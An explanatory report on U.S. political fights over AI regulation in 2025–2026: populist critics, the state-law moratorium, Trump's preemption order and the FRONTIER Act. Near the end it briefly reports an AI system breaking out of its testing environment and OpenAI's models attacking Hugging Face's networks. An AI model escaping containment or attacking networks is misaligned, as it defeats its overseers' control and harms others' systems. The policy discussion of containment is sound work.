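# Left and right populist critics of AI in the United States in 2026: where they agree and where they differ on regulation

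## The critics, their opponents and the powers of Washington and the states

During 2025 and 2026, some American politicians and activists who agreed on little else began to demand that government regulate artificial intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the most prominent on the populist left, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, was among the loudest on the populist right. Between them, these critics feared lost jobs, harm to children, higher electricity bills, the wealth and power of a few AI companies and, in some cases, the loss of human control over the technology. President Trump, most Republican leaders in Congress and much of the AI industry opposed them. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon, described as "longtime foes" in Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), spoke at the same event in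 Washington.

Populism is a way of doing politics that sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite and holds that government should carry out the people's will. The journalist John Judis, quoted by Political Research Associates (2017), calls left-wing populism "dyadic" because it sets the people against an elite, and right-wing populism "triadic" because right-wing populists also accuse the elite of coddling a third group, such as immigrants. Speaking at the Carnegie Council, he gave Sanders's attacks on the billionaire class as an example of the first and Trump as an example of the second. For the populist left the elite is mainly corporate wealth, while the populist right adds "globalist" bodies and cultural institutions such as universities and the press. On AI, the third group mostly drops out of the right's account. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* describes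 Bannon's targets as the "broligarchs" of Silicon Valley. This is probably one reason the two camps can sound so alike on AI.

Neither camp is a political party. Senator Sanders is an independent, and Bannon holds no office. Trump, the most successful right-wing populist in the country, opposes new AI rules, while many Democrats want much less regulation than Senator Sanders does. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that AI had upset the usual view of Republicans as the populists and Democrats as the defenders of institutions. They cited Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that the order served "economic elites" at the expense of consumers. They also pointed to Maryland, Arizona, North Carolina and Michigan, where progressives and Trump voters were turning out together against local data centers, the large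 computing sites on which AI runs.

### The people

Sanders caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate and twice ran for their presidential nomination. By December 2026 he had campaigned on AI for more than a year, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, he expects to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee again, which would let him call hearings.

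Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the group of left-wing Democrats in the House. Casar wrote a bill with Sanders to pause the development of advanced AI, but much of his program is about prices and wages. According to SAN, he wants to ban "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses AI and customers' personal data to set a different price for each customer, and to stop employers from setting wages the same way. Casar named Delta Air Lines as a company that already uses surveillance pricing; Delta disputed that it uses personal data to set prices. Casar would also abolish super PACs, the committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. He says that fear of AI industry money keeps candidates from talking about AI.

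Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, joined Sanders in proposing a national halt to new data centers. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts and her party's senior member on the Banking Committee, worked on consumer finance before she turned to AI. She has pressed the companies on electricity costs and on whether taxpayers might end up paying their debts.

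On the right, Bannon hosts the *War Room* podcast and worked in the White House in 2017. He advocates "economic nationalism", which would limit the power of global corporations over American workers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and the state's former attorney general, is the camp's main author of legislation and usually writes his AI bills with a Democrat. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who opposed federal limits on state AI laws, represented a Georgia district in the House until she resigned in January 2026 after a break with Trump.

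Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who ran for governor in 2026, has worked mostly on children's safety online and musicians' rights over their own voices. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed an AI "bill of rights" for his state in December 2025 and defends the states' power to pass such laws. Both are more conventional conservatives than Bannon and only loosely populist, but they side with him against the technology companies on AI.

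The critics' chief opponent is Trump. Their most persistent opponent in Congress is Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, through which many AI bills must pass. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations. In the White House, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios argued for light rules and for one national framework in place of state laws. Trump chose Sacks, an investor, as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, and Kratsios became director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025.

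The Democrats who favor lighter rules are harder to classify, because "lighter" depends on the comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would override state laws on AI development for three years and require the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, although some Democrats disliked the bill for overriding the states. Trahan wants further regulation. She said her bill should "just be the start", and her office has since promised another that would require independent experts to test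 leading models.

### The case against regulation

Opponents make two main arguments, and they bear on different proposals.

Cruz argues that a patchwork of state AI laws could strangle American innovation before it has a chance to compete abroad. If each of the 50 states writes its own law, a company must comply with all of them at once. A model sold over the internet is much the same product everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. Small firms, unlike large ones, often cannot pay lawyers to keep track of all these laws.

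The second argument is that a slowdown would not prevent dangerous systems, because a rival government would build them first, and that it would make Americans wait longer for any benefits of the technology. In September 2026, after people in the industry had warned that advanced AI might escape human control, Speaker of the House Mike Johnson replied that companies could police themselves and were free to slow down if they wished. But "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", he said, because the United States would lose its edge to China. Cruz sees values at stake as well as growth, and told Axios that the values of whichever nation wins the race "will dominate AI".

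Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draft its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

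Investors seem to take the cost of regulation seriously. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the November 2026 elections. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, attributed the fall partly to fear that the new Congress would slow AI development. It also cited doubts that the industry's huge spending would ever pay off, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors view regulation.

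The patchwork argument is about who should write the rules, so someone can accept it in full and still want strict national ones. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, objects to overriding the states only where the federal standard is too weak. The argument about China is strongest against a pause in development and much weaker against measures such as a duty to report layoffs, which would not slow the building of models. Where it does apply, the two sides disagree mainly about how to act on an uncertain danger. Sanders granted in December that the worst fears may prove misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

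### Statutes, orders and the states

The House and the Senate must pass a federal bill in identical form before it goes to the president, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block a bill that most senators support, a tactic called the filibuster. The main exception is a special procedure for budget bills, which need only a simple majority but must stick to taxes and spending. A party with a narrow majority therefore needs votes from the other party to pass almost any AI law. With Trump in office until January 2029, it also needs his signature or a great many Republican votes to override his veto. One way around a likely veto is to attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year.

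An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It requires no vote and can take effect at once, but the next president can revoke it as quickly. It cannot create a new crime or, by itself, cancel a state law. Trump's order of December 2025 directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier wrote that it "neutered" the states, but this goes too far, because a state law stands until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state's own legislature repeals it. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may still discourage a legislature from regulating AI.

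The populists disagree over whether to regulate AI by statute or executive order. Sanders wants Congress to legislate, while Bannon would rather have Trump act alone. Bannon told the September event that legislation would be "enormously complicated" and slow, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). He is right about the delay, but his route depends on a president who calls the danger a hoax, and a successor could undo whatever Trump ordered. Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, but only a president can formally do that under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino pointed out, so the speech changed no law.

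Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can use that power to displace state rules on a subject, which is called preemption. How much it displaces depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor. States cannot let employers pay most workers less, but many require more. Federal rules on nutrition labels are closer to a ceiling, since a state may not require a label on packaged food that differs from the federal one. Congress can also preempt state law and put little or nothing in its place, as it did in 1978 when it deregulated air fares and barred the states from regulating them. Much of the dispute over a "national standard" for AI is about which of these it would be. A company and its critics can both ask for a federal law even though the company wants a ceiling and its critics want a floor.

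### Three things called a moratorium

American politicians use the word "moratorium" for three proposals with different targets, and someone who supports one may well oppose another.

A state-law moratorium bars states from enforcing their own AI laws for a set number of years. In May 2025 the House, under Speaker Mike Johnson, passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. Populists on the left and right had both opposed it.

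The data center moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop new construction nationwide, and some towns and counties have imposed their own moratoriums. Companies could still improve their models with the computing power they already had, at least for a while.

A moratorium on AI development, or development pause, restricts AI laboratories. The main example is the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause work on advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across domains. Johnson said the country could not have this kind of moratorium. Sixteen months earlier, the House under his leadership had voted for the moratorium on state AI laws.

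### Where federal law stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. After the November elections, Claims Journal wrote that the Republican-led Congress had largely promoted AI and declined to restrict it. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is a narrow exception. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove them on request.

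The Sanders–Casar bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. In his December 2 speech, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders complained that Congress was letting companies develop and deploy AI "without even the most basic safeguards". At the federal level that is only a mild exaggeration, since most of the binding U.S. rules written specifically for AI are state laws.

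## The 2025 Senate vote that kept state AI laws in force

In mid-2025 Congress came close to suspending many of those state laws for ten years.

### A clause in the budget bill

On May 11, 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of what Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of mostly tax cuts and spending changes. Their part included a ban on state AI regulation, according to the tracker in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Because this was a budget bill, Republicans could pass it in the Senate without Democratic votes.

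The bill would have barred state and local governments, for ten years after enactment, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed such laws.

There were two exceptions. States could enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, and they could enforce laws meant mainly to promote AI, for instance by speeding up permits, if those laws put no special burdens on it. The second exception was also meant to protect general laws that treat AI like any other software. But its conditions were joined by "and", so read literally, it covered a general consumer law only if that law's main purpose was to promote AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, later Lori Trahan's co-author, read the exception more generously. He told a House hearing that states could still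 use fraud and deception laws that did not single out AI. A court might have agreed with him on the simpler ground that a general fraud law does not regulate AI at all.

The exception for criminal penalties was a late addition, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the whole ban, but the House Rules Committee turned her down. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

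Marjorie Taylor Greene voted yes, but twelve days later she wrote on X, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." The bill passed by one vote, so hers alone could have defeated it. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, put the AI section at about 450 words in a bill of more than 1,000 pages.

### The link to broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule limits budget bills to taxes and spending and excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. The House version simply banned states from enforcing AI laws, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought it unlikely to survive the rule. On June 5 Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore changed the ban so that states that kept enforcing AI laws would lose their share of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program. Congress created that fund of about $42 billion in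 2021 to extend internet access, largely in rural and poorer areas. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, let the ban stay in the bill. Four days later the committee published another version, which added $500 million for AI infrastructure and called the ban a "temporary pause".

Senators then disagreed about how much money a state stood to lose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a fact sheet from Cruz's side, described the pause as voluntary because only a state that took some of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the conditions applied to the whole $42.45 billion in broadband funding. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* explained that they covered money under "this section", which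 meant the entire broadband statute, and that federal officials could take back sums already promised and reissue them with the AI conditions attached. Her example was Utah, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Utah had been allotted $317 million for broadband but had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks, so all of it was at risk.

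Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely read the text as Cantwell did. If they were right, only a state that could do without its broadband grant had a real choice.

### The case for the ban

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, first proposed such a moratorium in 2024. David Sacks and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, backed the version in the bill, as did many technology companies and investors. Most argued against a patchwork of state laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how his company could comply with 50 sets of rules.

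Obernolte argued, more unusually, that state legislators become attached to the frameworks they write, and that their resistance had already stopped Congress from passing a federal privacy law. He said the same would happen with AI if Congress waited until the states had built up their own laws. He has a point about privacy, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, also found that disagreement over preemption had doomed recent privacy bills. But Carnegie described states as filling a gap that Congress had left, and the House clause would have reopened that gap without adding any federal rule.

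### Who opposed it, and why

Most of the opposition formed after the House vote. On June 3, 260 state legislators, from both parties and all 50 states, wrote to Congress opposing the ban. Later that month, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the leaders of both chambers to remove it. State attorneys general of both parties also objected. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, issued by Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, puts their number at 40, while Blackburn counted 37. All these officials were defending their own powers, and some did not oppose the administration's AI policy. The governors' letter endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance".

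On the right, opponents of the ban usually cited states' rights and the protection of children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law on AI and children. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the ban would undo it and that her legislature would not meet again for nearly two years. Greene called the clause a violation of states' rights and added that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Religious conservatives had a further reason, which Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traced to the belief that God made human beings in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Still, a group of Christian ministers had written to the White House in May that they wanted AI to accelerate, but "responsibly".

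Opponents on the left, including Bernie Sanders and Democratic Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, talked more about consumers, workers and discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that states would lose protections against biased decisions in housing, credit and hiring. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, with more than 40,000 members, said the ban would block state laws to protect workers from automation. Opponents on the left also raised concerns about child safety. Some of the most forceful opponents belonged to neither camp. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

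Both sides criticized the technology companies in similar terms. Markey accused Republicans of trying to "line the pockets of Big Tech billionaires". Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*.

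The distrust had different origins, however. The Associated Press reported that many conservatives resented what they saw as censorship by social media companies during the pandemic and around elections. The left's complaint was about profit and unaccountable power. This difference would probably have mattered a good deal if senators had been deciding which rules to write. State laws against algorithmic discrimination are close to what Cruz attacked as "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI", and many on the populist right would agree with him. But the vote was only about whether states could keep their own laws, so progressives who wanted to save California's and conservatives who wanted to save Tennessee's could vote the same way without approving of each other's laws.

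### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Cruz could lose very few Republican votes, and Marsha Blackburn had doubted the ban from the start. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which restricts the use of AI to copy a musician's voice or likeness without consent. On Sunday, June 29, the two senators announced a deal. The ban would last five years instead of ten and would exempt state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and people's rights to their own name, image and voice.

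States could enforce the exempted laws only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, published that same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) objected that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily find that disproportionate. They thought the comma between the list of exemptions and the condition suggested that the condition applied to every item, not just the last, which was common law (the rules on matters such as negligence that judges have built up case by case). They concluded that the laws Blackburn meant to save would most likely lose their protection.

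R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* supported the deal and presented the new wording as a clarification, which named a few kinds of law that the ban already spared because they applied generally. Opponents found the new text worse than the old. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected that people harmed by AI might now lose even their common-law claims. Cantwell and Markey, both Democrats, collected such objections in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Alongside unions, civil liberties groups and consumer advocates, they quoted Bannon and Davis, who said the deal had a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

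Blackburn withdrew within 24 hours. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let the technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not reject preemption in principle, but she wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy first.

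Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". He was partly right about the pressure, since Bannon and others had angrily contacted Blackburn's office. But the text was also flawed, and Tennessee's musicians had as much reason as Bannon to fear the flaw. It is difficult to say whether the pressure or the flaw influenced Blackburn more.

### How much agreement the vote showed

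Late on Monday, June 30, Blackburn and Cantwell introduced an amendment to strike the whole section, joined by Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. the next day, near the end of a 27-hour voting session. Cruz himself voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, who also opposed the larger bill, voted against it. That bill passed the Senate 51–50 without the ban, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4.

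Many people took the 99-1 vote as proof of consensus. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said it reflected how unpopular unregulated AI was with voters and legislators in both parties (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). Blackburn (2025) wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that senators from both parties had "united to defeat this measure".

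The contest was close. Republicans held 53 seats, so the amendment needed all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and four Republicans. In *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, Andrews counted four Republican senators who had openly opposed the ban from the beginning, including Blackburn. If she had kept to the deal and nobody had replaced her, the vote would have tied 50–50, which defeats an amendment. Cruz said afterward that the deal could have "passed easily" with her support, though Collins may have been a fifth Republican opponent, which makes "easily" doubtful. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the ban, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

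After Blackburn changed sides, the ban's supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, recalled that around one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". The Hill reported that Cruz told the Senate many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". According to Axios (2025), he suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted, and Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Republicans who had been ready to accept the ban on Sunday then had to choose publicly between a ban that was already lost and a measure that their own governors wanted.

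This account explains the 99 votes better than a sudden consensus does. The roll call is good evidence that at least 51 senators rejected the ban, but weak evidence of what the other 48 who voted to strike it believed. Not everyone who sincerely opposed the ban wanted more regulation of AI, and some Republicans were worried about their states' internet grants. The letters from state officials and a May poll of 1,022 voters, 59% of whom opposed a ten-year moratorium, are better evidence of broad opposition. The poll should be treated with some caution because Common Sense Media commissioned it with the firm Echelon Insights.

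### The defense bill

Republican leaders kept trying to preempt state AI laws after the vote. In July the administration's AI Action Plan proposed withholding broadband money from states whose AI laws it found too burdensome. In November, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were trying to put preemption into the annual defense authorization bill, the NDAA. Trump publicly endorsed the plan the next day, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

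This time the procedure favored the opponents, because a defense bill, unlike a budget bill, can be filibustered, so Democrats could block it without Republican help. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called preemption "a poison pill". Several Republicans also opposed it, including Josh Hawley, Greene and the governors Ron DeSantis and Huckabee Sanders.

In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure, and negotiators left it out of the final text published on December 7. Because neither chamber voted on the measure, no roll call shows who stopped it. The Democrats' power to filibuster was probably enough by itself to block it, and the Republican objections made it harder for Scalise to present the plan as his party's position. On December 11, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

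## The fight in 2026 over whether federal law should override state AI laws

Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws by the time Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot suspend a state law, so he turned to lawsuits and federal grants, and told his advisers to write a bill that would override state laws. During 2026, members of Congress drafted several such bills themselves, most with far more federal regulation than the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025.

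### The December 2025 order

In his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that fifty sets of rules were hard on start-ups and that some state laws reached beyond the state's own borders. He also accused states of making companies build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directed several agencies to put pressure on the states until it did.

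The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers could argue, among other things, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already displace it. Both arguments are difficult. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, although farmers elsewhere raised nearly all the pigs. A state law is therefore not invalid merely because companies in other states must adapt to it. There were also few federal AI regulations that could displace state laws.

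Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The theory seems to be that a company deceives its customers if it obeys a state by making its model less accurate. To use this theory against a state, the government would have to show that the state's law requires false answers. Trump claimed only that Colorado's law "may even force" models to give them.

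The order also used federal funding to put pressure on states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list were to lose their "non-deployment" broadband funds, roughly the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. This was a smaller threat than Cruz's 2025 clause, at least as Cantwell had read that clause. Agencies were also to review their other discretionary grants and decide whether they could require states either to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding promise not to enforce one during the grant.

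Finally, Trump asked two of his advisers to recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave in place those on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The child safety exception addressed the objection that had done most to turn Republicans such as Blackburn against the 2025 ban. But the exceptions applied only to the recommendation, so the order did not stop the task force from suing over state child safety laws.

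### The states carry on

The threats did not stop state legislatures from regulating AI. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing so. Illinois lawmakers passed a safety law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, as California and New York had already done. Connecticut required employers that give notice of mass layoffs to tell the state whether AI was involved. The order may still have kept some bills from reaching a vote, but such bills are hard to count.

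In March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the proposal, states would keep their zoning power over AI infrastructure and decide how their own police and schools use AI. They would not be able to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

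On child safety, the March proposal looks narrower than the order. The order had exempted "child safety protections" without qualification, while in the proposal the White House wanted to preserve "laws of general applicability", including those that protect children. A ban on child sexual abuse material is generally applicable because it covers such images however someone makes them, but a law on how chatbot companies must treat minors is aimed at AI and might not qualify.

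By summer the administration had a reason to want federal powers of its own. In April Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from access to Fable 5, a public model of the same class, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described the government as caught by surprise and using powers not designed for AI. He took no firm view on whether the decision was right, but he objected that the company had no due process and the government had no proper statute. This argument for a federal law differs from the one about a patchwork of state laws, because the government could have a statute for such emergencies without overriding any state law.

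### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June

Jay Obernolte supported the 2025 ban, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan agreed after the Mythos announcement. In early June they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing a bill.

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development meant roughly everything a company does before it releases the model, such as training and safety testing. States could still regulate what happens after release, and general laws, such as those on civil rights, privacy and product liability, would still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described this as much narrower than the 2025 ban, which had not been limited to development.

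In return, the largest companies would have owed new duties to the federal government. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put the threshold for the heaviest duties at $500 million in revenue. Those companies would have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire a licensed outside organization to check every six months whether the plan was adequate. Developers would also have had to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

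*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal law, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". Trahan's office counted only two California laws as preempted. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would have preempted in part, requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

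This count is generous, because a state whose law Congress has "federalized" can no longer enforce its own version or strengthen it. State attorneys general would also have had less independence than the word "cooperative" suggests. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explained that the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own.

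The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return" (*New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*). "Nothing in return" is unfair to the draft, which included audits that no state had managed to set up. Gizmodo also reported an advocacy group's poll in which 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed weakening their states' AI laws on catastrophic risk.

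Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it canceled more state law than it replaced. The federal duties concerned catastrophic risk, while the preemption clause covered every state law aimed at AI development, whatever its purpose. No earlier federal statute had used the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how courts would read it. The Future of Privacy Forum gave the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it governed how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But if complying meant retraining the model, a company could argue that the state was regulating development.

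Bullock proposed "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it replaced them with federal rules on the same subjects. He expected most AI safety advocates, and perhaps child safety groups, to stop opposing a bill that did this clearly.

### The FRONTIER Act of July

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan came close to doing so when they and two more members from each party introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives.

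The bill would override state laws on what AI developers must disclose, who must audit them and which incidents they must report, but only for catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. States could still pass laws to protect minors from AI, regulate the businesses that use it and set rules for their own agencies. Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press releases, carried an endorsement from the consumer group Public Knowledge and credited the narrower preemption clause to comments on the June draft.

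But the sponsors also removed the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it. Trahan's office had defended the limit in June as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged".

They also rearranged the federal duties. Any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A company that had also spent $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, would need a public safety plan and a yearly audit of whether it followed that plan. Only companies with $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed organization to assess whether the plan was good enough. In June the sponsors had wanted to require that assessment for every large frontier developer.

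The most important addition would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

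This procedure would also be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would probably have ruled out using export controls against Fable 5, if such a risk was the government's reason. It would also limit what the President could do by executive order, the route Bannon prefers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed several of the changes but objected to the timing. ARI's president, Brad Carson, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill's text supports his objection, since it sets no later date for preemption to begin but gives large companies a year to publish their safety plans.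 The first assessments by licensed organizations would be due a year after the government had licensed one able to do the work. Carson also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. ARI separately criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The same week, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was imperfect but could pass. After OpenAI's models attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, he asked for a committee vote in September and new language on containment, as Defense One reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment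 language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Later proposals

In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It can reach further than a duty to publish plans, because a company could publish everything required and still have been careless. It is also vaguer, since regulators or courts have to decide afterward what was reasonable.

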